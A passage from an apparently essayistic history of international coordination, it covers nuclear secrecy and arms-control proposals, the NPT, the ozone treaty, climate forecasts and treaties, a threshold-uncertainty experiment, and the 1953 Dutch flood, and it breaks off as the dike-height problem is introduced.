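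Szilard's judgement in 1939 is more impressive, because other leading physicists had the same facts and disagreed with him. Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, which draws on the physicists' letters and recollections, recounts that when Szilard asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep fission research secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

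Szilard and his friends proposed that laboratories outside the dictatorships share their results privately. Physicists would still send papers to the journals, which would record the date and delay printing, so that a scientist who kept quiet could still prove he had been first. By early April 1939 most of the people who mattered had agreed. Fermi disliked the plan but accepted a majority decision. Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that a bomb was feasible or that the secret could be kept. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington also promised support.

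Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the secrecy pact. They had already published the news that fission releases neutrons, and they believed in open science. They also needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, and they found it hard to believe that everyone would obey an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. This was a stag hunt with many hunters, in which Joliot could safely withhold his results only if he trusted every other laboratory to do the same. Szilard's side had given him little reason for that trust. Szilard had written in February that a cable might follow, but none came for weeks. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote that he was working on fission himself, but did not mention secrecy.

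Once Joliot declined, Columbia released its papers as well. On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and official research began in both countries.

Secrecy worked better in 1940, when the war had changed what scientists wanted. At Columbia, Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Szilard asked him not to publish. Fermi objected angrily, but the university's senior physicist finally sided with Szilard. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly, gave up on it and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Szilard also persuaded a Princeton physicist to hold back a paper that in effect explained how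 to make plutonium. By the summer, an American committee of physicists was screening all fission papers without government involvement.

Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is possible, though the German project was also short of money and staff. Secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

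### The Franck Report

In June 1945, two months before Hiroshima, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, sent the US government a secret warning. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that neither secrecy nor control of uranium could protect the United States for more than a few years.

| Forecast in June 1945 | Outcome |
|---|---|
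| An arms race will begin by the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb | Stalin began a crash programme in August 1945 |
| Other nations may need three or four years to overcome the American head start | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949 |
| They may need eight to ten years to draw even | The Soviet stockpile was still far smaller in 1955 and overtook the American one only in the late 1970s |

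The second forecast is the most impressive. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviet Union to need about twenty years.

Franck and colleagues thought every great power would dread nuclear war, so "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" could prevent a treaty. They therefore wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it. They argued that a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly dropped it on a city would struggle to persuade anyone that it wanted to abolish the weapon. The government used the bomb without demonstrating it first.

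It isn't clear that a demonstration would have produced a treaty, since Soviet spies had already told Stalin about the project. Franck and colleagues also had little faith in deterrence, because they expected a surprise attack to be so tempting that a larger stockpile would not keep the United States safe. The only effective alternative to a treaty they saw was scattering the country's cities and industry. They did not foresee missile submarines, which can survive a surprise attack and strike back.

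### Why inspection was not enough

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to work out how international control might function. Their leader was David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, supplied much of the physics. The result is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

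In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected a ban on nuclear weapons enforced by inspections. They argued that making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb involve many of the same steps, so an inspector would have to judge what a government intended to do with a legal plant. One type of uranium plant might need 300 inspectors. They would have to know as much as the people running it, and few good scientists would want a career in policing. Each country would also suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

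The consultants proposed to change what counted as a violation. An international authority would own the uranium supply and operate every dangerous plant. Nations could still do safer work, such as research with small reactors. An inspector who found a national uranium plant wouldn't need to ask what it was for, because its existence would break the rules. The authority would also spread its plants around the world. A government that seized the ones on its territory would alarm everyone else, and other countries would have plants nearby that they could use to respond.

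People who put their hopes in greater intelligence have this kind of invention in mind. It turned a nearly impossible verification problem into a much easier one. The consultants started with very different views and agreed on the essentials after about a month of study, and they believed that others who studied the facts might do the same. But all five were Americans advising one government, and they could settle their disagreements by studying the facts because they already wanted the same thing.

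### The Baruch Plan, clause by clause

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept most of the consultants' design and added punishments.

| Clause | What Baruch proposed |
|---|---|
| Ownership | An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all dangerous activities, control uranium and thorium, and alone do research on atomic explosives |
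| Inspection | The Authority would license and inspect all other atomic work, and its staff would have free access |
| Sanctions | Offenders would face swift and certain punishment for such acts as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and no country could veto it |
| Order of steps | The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the controls and punishments were working |

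The third clause conflicted with a basic United Nations rule that lets each of five great powers veto action by the Security Council, which can order sanctions or military force. Baruch argued that there was no time for long debates because a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), an American foreign-policy institute, notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.

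Abolishing the veto probably added less security than Baruch thought. Punishing the Soviet Union by force would have meant a world war under any voting rules. Abolishing the veto could have made such a war legal without making other countries willing to fight it. If they were willing, they would already have known when to act from the warning built into the consultants' plan.

### Who should go first

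Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic bombs and destroy all existing ones within three months. They would work out supervision afterwards and keep the veto.

| | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | The Soviet Union opens its territory and hands over its uranium | The United States destroys its bombs |
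| **Later** | The United States gives up its bombs | Both sides accept inspection |
| **Danger if the process stops halfway** | The United States keeps its monopoly and knows where Soviet mines and plants are | The Soviet Union keeps a larger army and can build bombs in secret |

This was the commitment problem of Hume's farmers, since whoever went first had to trust the other to finish the job.

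A standard remedy is to divide a large exchange into small steps, so that neither side ever risks much. Acheson's committee wanted to introduce international control in stages for this reason. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, committee member Vannevar Bush pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. He argued that if the United States gave up its nuclear monopoly all at once, the Soviet Union would be the stronger power.

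But the stages protected only one side. The consultants promised that if the plan collapsed at any point, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position", which reassured Washington and alarmed Moscow. They had been reluctant to write about stages because they feared this would imply distrust, and they added a section when the committee insisted. They had solved the technical problem, but they left the schedule, over which the negotiations were likely to fail, to diplomats. They wrote that the timing might decide whether countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked.

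The Soviet objections deserve more credit than they often get. The Authority would have run mines and plants on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes in any international body. Ten of the twelve members of the United Nations commission that debated the plan sided with the Americans. Baruch also set no date for the United States to give up its bombs.

Soviet leaders also softened their position a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes archive documents showing that one of their scientific advisers warned in October 1946 that they seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies.

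The Soviet plan had a serious flaw. Gromyko told a closed meeting in July that the Security Council could punish violators, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. But the Soviet Union could have vetoed any punishment of itself. A ban without inspection would also have depended on good faith, which both governments lacked.

Perhaps no order of steps would have worked. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. The first claim suggests a conflict of interest, but the second suggests a commitment problem, since Stalin may have wanted a bomb largely because he expected the Americans to keep theirs. The evidence doesn't distinguish well between these explanations. Ignorance had little to do with the failure. The commission approved the American plan in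 December 1946 with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, the Soviet Union vetoed it in the Security Council in 1948, and the talks ended in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet test.

### The bargain of 1968

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, succeeded by requiring much less. It recognises as nuclear powers the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promised not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology and gained some assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs.

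The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided the dispute over who should go first because it did not require either superpower to give up any weapons. Both also wanted to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons. For many other countries, the choice resembled a stag hunt, since they preferred to go without a bomb as long as their rivals did too.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check states' promises not to divert nuclear material to weapons mainly by accounting. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what they can weigh and sample, using seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 180, it should have 520 left. If inspectors find 519, they need to know whether the missing kilogram is a measurement error or a theft. The agency treats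 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month.

Accounting for nuclear material has limits that the consultants of 1946 would have recognised. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Accounting also can't find a plant that a government never declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq, a member in good standing, had run a large secret programme. The agency then drew up a stronger agreement with wider access and sampling of soil and dust, but each state chooses whether to sign it. Proposals for AI-run verification largely aim to make such checks cheaper and less intrusive.

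In March 1963 President Kennedy said that he could imagine 15 to 25 countries having nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Kennedy was giving a warning and did not attach a probability to it, unlike the experts whose proliferation forecasts the psychologist Philip Tetlock later scored. Still, nine is far fewer than many informed people feared.

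### Alliances, deterrence and luck

Alliances and pressure from the superpowers may explain the low number of nuclear-armed states better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. West Germany and Japan could have built bombs, but they had American protection and good reason not to endanger it. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which also depended on its protection, to stop their weapons work. The Soviet Union tightly controlled its allies' nuclear activities. On this view, countries that didn't need a bomb signed the treaty, and those that badly wanted one stayed out, as India, Pakistan and Israel did, or left, as North Korea announced it would in 2003.

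Alliances explain many countries' decisions not to build nuclear weapons, but not all of them. Sweden worked on a bomb and gave it up without having a formal alliance. The rivals Argentina and Brazil ended their suspected weapons programmes and in 1991, before either had joined the NPT, set up a joint agency to inspect each other. Inspections can show a government what its neighbour is doing, which alliances can't. The treaty also gave the superpowers legitimate grounds for the pressure they applied. Alliances probably mattered more in Europe and East Asia, and verification mattered more elsewhere, though we can't test this.

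Deterrence is also a rival explanation for why no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If attacking means being destroyed in return, governments have a reason to hold back even if they don't trust each other. However, deterrence depends on weapons and warning systems working properly, and they have come close to failing. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of its arming steps. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided it was a false alarm.

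Eighty years without nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the annual risk had been 1 percent, the chance of getting through eighty years without a nuclear war would still have been about 45 percent. If the annual risk had been 0.1 percent, the chance would have been about 92 percent. The record therefore favours the lower estimate by only about two to one, and some of what looks like successful coordination may be luck.

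### Nuclear arms control in 2026

The United States and Russia eventually agreed to limit their own weapons. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but promised to stay within the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

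NPT members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty. The conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the United States insisted on criticising Iran in the text. Iran refused, and objected that the document no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talks about disarmament, their side of the 1968 bargain.

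These failures are less damaging than they may sound. The conference works by consensus, so any one of about 190 members can block a text, and the treaty remains in force even if no text is adopted. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, calls the rejected document very modest and finds that governments still support the treaty in words but do too little to carry it out.

The dispute over Iran may do more lasting harm. The facilities that the United States and Israel attacked were under international safeguards. A government that admits inspectors has to declare where its plants are, and it will be less willing to do so if it thinks an enemy may bomb them.

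## The ozone layer and the climate

Countries cooperated to protect the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, once scientists explained the danger. They have done much less about climate change, even though scientists forecast it earlier and, on the whole, more accurately. One might expect cooperation on both problems because countries damage the atmosphere as a by-product of keeping food cold or burning coal, whereas rival powers build weapons because they fear each other.

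### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone. CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground, which made them safe to use but also lets them drift upwards intact. High in the atmosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and passes it to a loose oxygen atom. It can then react with more ozone, so one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

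At the time nobody had measured any loss, and the forecasts kept changing. In 1979 the American National Academy of Sciences expected CFCs eventually to destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer. By 1984 it had lowered that estimate to between 2 and 4 percent. In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this ozone hole, because the models left out reactions that occur on cloud particles in extreme cold.

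Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while research flights were still collecting the measurements that firmly linked the ozone hole to chlorine. The treaty required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, with a 1996 deadline for rich countries. When the negotiators agreed on the treaty, they had a sound idea of what was causing the damage but a poor forecast of it.

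### What made countries join

In *Environment and Statecraft*, the economist Scott Barrett reproduces the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimates of what the treaty was worth to the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All members carry out the treaty** | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| **Only the United States carries it out** | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

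The benefits come mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer far into the future, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the agency estimated that even the benefits of acting alone were 65 times the costs, so it could have been badly wrong without changing the conclusion. The United States gained by cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. Its largest CFC producer, DuPont, also had reason to expect good business in substitutes, and came out in favour of international limits in 1986.

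Other countries had less to gain. People with darker skin get far fewer skin cancers, and a poor country that wanted cheap refrigerators might reasonably leave the expense to others. The treaty dealt with this partly by restricting members' trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) explain in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* that if a country loses more from such restrictions than it gains from free riding, it will want to join as long as it expects others to join too.

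Suppose there are 100 equal countries, and staying out of the treaty saves a country 4 units. Each member's refusal to trade costs an outsider 0.1 units. With 20 members, an outsider loses 2 units and saves 4, so it stays out. With 60 members, it loses 6 and saves 4, so it joins. The turning point is 40 members. The trade restrictions thus changed a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which joining is worthwhile only if enough others join. The treaty would take effect only after at least 11 countries, together responsible for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it, so no country risked being one of only a few members.

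Poorer countries also got ten extra years and, from 1990, money from a Multilateral Fund that rich countries pay into. China and India stayed out until members had agreed on the fund, which suggests that the trade restrictions alone were not enough to make them join. The payments are still modest. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty. Of that, $335 million was left over from earlier years.

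People who put their hopes in better thinking could point to institutional design like this, since someone had to work out the trade rule, the entry condition and the fund. But the designers had an easy case, because the largest users of CFCs wanted a deal, a few companies made most of the chemicals, and the phase-out was cheap.

### The recovery, and a leak in the treaty

Members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

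NOAA (2026), the American agency for oceans and atmosphere, reported in November that the 2026 ozone hole covered an average of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season and was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. It was large because an unusually strong ring of winds trapped cold air over Antarctica. With the chlorine and bromine levels of the year 2000, the same weather would have produced a hole roughly 10 to 20 percent larger. The size of the hole in any one year depends heavily on the weather, so neither the small hole of 2025 nor the large one of 2026 is strong evidence about the recovery. The steady fall in chlorine and bromine levels is better evidence.

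The treaty does have a serious gap. It doesn't limit ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstocks (raw materials for other chemicals), because experts in the 1990s thought that only 0.5 percent would leak and that production would shrink. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, put the usual leak at 3.6 percent, and feedstock use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. If this continues, the amount of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine above the middle latitudes will return to its 1980 level in about 2073 instead of 2066. The experts' forecasts were wrong, but the gap would be fairly cheap to close if members agreed to do it.

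Checking compliance is much easier than for nuclear weapons, because the gases mix through the whole atmosphere and any country with the right instruments can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which the treaty had banned everywhere since 2010, were rising. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. The monitoring network still has large gaps, especially in the global South. At their November 2026 meeting, the treaty's members couldn't agree on how to run new stations there, or on stronger measures against illegal trade.

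The treaty has also become part of climate policy. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but trap a lot of heat. In Kigali in 2016, members agreed to cut these too, which should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

### Arrhenius and the greenhouse effect

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how much the Earth would warm if the air contained more carbon dioxide (CO2). He found that each doubling adds about the same amount of warming, which in modern notation is

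ΔT = S × log₂(C/C₀),

where C₀ is the old concentration, C the new one and S the warming from one doubling. Arrhenius first put S at 5 to 6°C, and climate scientists now think about 3°C is most likely. The concentration in 2026 is 54 percent above its pre-industrial level, and log₂(1.54) is about 0.62. With S at 3°C, that means about 1.9°C of warming from CO2 alone once the oceans have caught up.

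MIRI's review of long-range planning credits Arrhenius with surprisingly good modelling for the information he had, but finds two errors that matter for policy. He badly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels, and in 1896 thought CO2 would take thousands of years to double. He also expected warming to benefit humanity, and looked forward to "ages with more equable and better climates". Few people acted on his work. If they had believed all of it, they might have burned more coal to bring about the warming.

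Arrhenius's case shows that a forecaster can get the hardest scientific question nearly right and still give harmful advice. He could calculate the physics, but he misjudged emissions because he misjudged economic growth. He also misjudged the benefits of warming, partly because he was judging from Stockholm, where a warmer climate sounds more attractive than it does in Dhaka.

### How accurate the climate models were

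Later models did well too. The most systematic test, *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020), covers 17 projections of global temperature, 14 from papers published between 1970 and 1993 and three from the early reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It compares each projection only with temperatures after its publication, up to 2017 at the latest, so modellers could not have adjusted their models to fit the temperatures used in the test.

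Ten of the 17 projections of warming over time were consistent with what happened, four showed too much warming and three showed too little. A projection can be wrong because the modeller misunderstood the climate or because people emitted more or less than the modeller assumed. To test the physics separately from the emissions assumptions, Hausfather and colleagues also compared the warming per unit of forcing. Forcing is the extra heat, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap. They multiplied the warming per unit of forcing by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of CO2, to get a temperature.

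For example, suppose a model assumes that forcing will grow by 0.6 watts per square metre each decade and projects 0.3°C of warming per decade. Forcing actually grows by 0.4 watts per square metre and the world warms by 0.2°C. The projected warming is 50 percent too high, but the ratio of warming to forcing is 0.5 in both cases, which implies 1.85°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the model's physics was right. On this second test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

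These counts slightly overstate the models' accuracy. "Consistent" means only that the difference fell within the statistical uncertainty, and several of the 17 are different scenarios run on the same model. Some of the oldest projections also got the right temperature because two errors cancelled out. They ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made them too hot, and left out every greenhouse gas except CO2, which made them too cool. Still, this is a very good record for forecasts that ran for decades. In eight of the 17 projections, the assumed forcing was clearly too strong or too weak, so people's actions were often harder to predict than the climate's response.

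### Emissions under Kyoto and Paris

Governments had these forecasts when they negotiated the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, in which industrial countries promised to cut their emissions to about 5 percent below the 1990 level, on average, between 2008 and 2012. Many other members, including China, had no obligation to cut anything, and the United States rejected the treaty, with opposition from both Democrats and Republicans (Sunstein 2008). A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall later, with a 30 percent penalty, but it could escape the penalty by leaving the treaty. Canada announced in 2011 that it would leave.

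American self-interest favored joining the ozone treaty but not Kyoto. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated in 2000 that Kyoto would cost the United States about $325 billion and bring it about $12 billion in benefits. Such estimates depend heavily on the weight given to future generations and to the risk of disaster, and a treaty that cut emissions so little could hardly have brought large benefits. But a government that believed anything close to these numbers had no selfish reason to join. Trade restrictions like Montreal's would also have been much harder to threaten, because nearly every product takes fossil fuel to make, and a country that refused to import them all would have hurt itself badly.

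Most countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their targets, some easily because heavy industry in eastern Europe had collapsed after 1990. Meanwhile, global fossil-fuel emissions rose from about 25 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2000 to more than 33 billion in 2010, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026) from CSIRO, Australia's science agency.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced binding emissions cuts with targets that each country sets for itself. Nearly every country joined, and there is no penalty for missing a target. Members aim to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

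The newest figures are slightly better than the headlines of the past decade. Fossil-fuel emissions will probably fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, according to Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). Much of the fall is due to the conflict with Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and cut oil use. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5 percent fall to a 0.6 percent rise, so there may be no fall at all. Including deforestation and other land-use changes, total CO2 emissions reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes. At that rate, in less than four years the world will have emitted all the CO2 it can while keeping an even chance of staying below 1.5°C of warming. It will reach the equivalent limit for 2°C in about 24 years.

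Governments acted on a poor forecast of ozone loss but mostly didn't act on a good forecast of warming. The cost of acting, and who had to pay it, explains much more of this difference than ignorance does.

### An experiment with a known and an unknown threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment suggests that not knowing where a climate threshold lies may still matter a great deal. Many climate scientists worry about such thresholds, beyond which some large change, such as the loss of an ice sheet, becomes unstoppable. The experiment tested how people cooperate when they know where the threshold is and when they don't.

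They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and divided them into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and up to ten expensive ones at €1. Each chip bought paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. The students first announced a nonbinding target for the group and a nonbinding pledge of their own, then decided how many chips to buy.

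In the simplest version, everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips to avoid the disaster. If each student buys 15, each spends €6 and gets back €7.50. A student who then buys none saves €6 but causes the disaster for the whole group, and loses €15 plus €0.75 in reduced benefits. This makes the game a stag hunt, so talking helps.

In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Within that range, each additional chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student. With the €0.05 benefit, the chip is worth €0.20 to the student who buys it and €2 to the group. An expensive chip costs €1, so the group should buy all 200 chips, but each student would rather leave the expensive ones to others. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, even though the disaster and the average threshold are unchanged.

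Barrett and Dannenberg ran ten groups in each of four versions.

| What the students didn't know | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| **The size of the loss (€10 to €20)** | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| **The threshold (100 to 200 chips)** | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| **Both** | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Not knowing how bad the disaster would be did no harm, but when the students didn't know the threshold, they pledged more and bought about half as much. Most of them bought less than they had promised, whereas 98 percent kept their word when they knew the threshold. Two groups failed despite knowing it, and in each of them a single student broke a pledge. The students were equally honest in both cases and kept their promises when it was in their interest.

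Better knowledge can therefore change people's incentives, which is a stronger effect than helping them respond well to the incentives they already have. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett argues that an agreement enforces itself when the threshold for catastrophe is known, because the threat of catastrophe is enough to deter countries from breaking it. This is an important exception to the sceptics' claim that facts can't resolve a conflict of interests.

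But the knowledge has to be precise. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of w chips, one more chip is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to the student who buys it, which covers the €1 price only if w is less than about 16. Narrowing the range from 20 chips to 15 would therefore give students a selfish reason to buy the last expensive chips, but narrowing it from 100 to 50 would not, even though that would be a major research achievement. Barrett and Dannenberg tested for such a dividing line in 2014, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, and found that behaviour did change sharply around it.

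Barrett doubts that climate science can ever reduce uncertainty about the threshold enough for countries to cooperate. He told Climate Central that the uncertainty would have to be close to zero, and that too much about abrupt climate change is unknown for that. He may be right, though it is hard to know in advance what better models could do. A more basic problem is that governments are in a different position from the students, who all stood to lose €15 within minutes. The politicians who would have to cut emissions will mostly be out of office when the ice sheets are lost, and some countries would lose much more than others. Governments might therefore cooperate less well than the students did, even if they knew the threshold precisely.

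### When the clean choice becomes the cheap one

Climate policy has arguably still partly worked, through falling technology prices. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 percent during the 2010s, and the price of lithium-ion batteries fell nearly as much. Where solar power is the cheapest way to make electricity, a country gains by building it whatever its neighbours do. It doesn't need to trust them, and no one needs to punish it for staying out of a treaty. The United States was in roughly the same position over CFCs.

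Solar panels have become about 20 percent cheaper with each doubling of the total number ever made. After ten doublings, the price is about 11 percent (0.8¹⁰) of what it was. Germany created much of the demand for the expensive early panels by guaranteeing high prices for solar electricity from 2000. German electricity customers in effect paid to make panels cheaper for the whole world. Chinese manufacturers, with a lot of government support, then drove the cost down further. Neither country needed everyone else's agreement, and both hoped to build an industry.

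CSIRO reports that solar, wind and electric vehicles now offset about two thirds of the emissions growth that rising demand would otherwise cause. Half of the emissions they avoid are in China, which Kyoto never required to make cuts. Forty countries, which produce 26 percent of the world's fossil emissions, cut those emissions significantly over the past decade while their economies grew, up from 22 countries in the decade before. Total CO2 emissions grew by 0.3 percent a year over the past decade, down from 1.7 percent previously. Clean technology explains only part of this slowdown, because land-use emissions also fell by about a fifth.

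I find this the best evidence so far for the optimists, though it supports a narrower claim than they usually make. Engineers made agreement less necessary by reducing the cost that governments had been arguing over, but they didn't help governments agree. AI might do more for the climate by designing better batteries than by drafting better treaties.

The treaties may also deserve some credit. Kyoto and Paris gave governments a reason to subsidise clean energy, and nobody can say how far prices would have fallen without them. Trade measures are also returning in a milder form. In 2026 the European Union began to apply a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and a few other goods, which gives exporting countries a reason to price carbon themselves.

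But emissions are still growing, though more slowly, and warming depends on the total CO2 that people have emitted. Glen Peters, a climate researcher in Oslo, points out in Global Carbon Budget's announcement that a one-year drop isn't a peak unless structural change is driving it, and that the changes so far aren't enough. His colleague Corinne Le Quéré is more hopeful and thinks faster deployment could make emissions start falling within a few years. Both could be right, since coal use is still rising slightly and India's emissions will grow by about 4.4 percent in 2026.

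Cheap technology also can't remove the free-rider problem when the clean option has no benefit beyond helping the climate. Solar panels produce electricity that people will buy, but a machine that takes CO2 out of the air only makes the planet slightly cooler. Carbon removal, excluding tree planting and similar methods, currently offsets less than 30 minutes' worth of fossil emissions a year.

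## Preparing for floods and pandemics

A dike protects only the people behind it, so a government can prepare for floods without a treaty and tax everyone who benefits. Removing carbon dioxide from the air, by contrast, helps every country. Preparing for pandemics is partly a national problem, since a country can stock masks and train staff for itself, and partly an international one, because diseases cross borders. If ignorance were the main reason for poor preparation, a good warning should be enough to make governments prepare better.

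### Warnings before the flood of 1953

On the night of 31 January 1953, a storm drove the North Sea through the dikes of the southwestern Netherlands. *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (van Dantzig, 1956) reports that the dikes broke in 67 places, more than 1,800 people died, and the damage was 1.5 to 2 billion guilders.

Engineers traditionally built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. In 1939 the Dutch engineer Pieter Wemelsfelder showed why this was unsafe. He counted how often high tides at Hook of Holland had exceeded each height between 1888 and 1937, and found that the frequency halved with roughly every 21 centimetres of additional height. The data suggested no maximum, and a government committee appointed in 1940 agreed that there was no practical upper limit. During the 1953 flood, the sea at Hook of Holland reached about 3.85 metres. According to a version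 of Wemelsfelder's trend line that mathematicians fitted afterward, a flood that high should happen about once in 270 years.

Johan van Veen, an engineer in the national water department, had also warned for years that many dikes in the southwest were too low. But the war and then the cost of rebuilding the country came first, and officials kept much of the bad news from the public. Plans for closing the sea inlets reached the responsible minister only days before the flood.

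Within weeks of the disaster the government appointed the Delta Commission, with van Veen as its secretary, although the engineers knew little more in March 1953 than they had before the flood. On the commission's advice the Netherlands built dams and barriers across most of the inlets and raised the dikes elsewhere. These Delta Works took more than forty years, and the last large barrier, the Maeslantkering near Rotterdam, opened in 1997.

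### Van Dantzig's rule for the height of a dike

If no height is completely safe, someone has to decide how high to build. The commission's advisers put this problem to David van Dantzig, a mathematician in Amsterdam.

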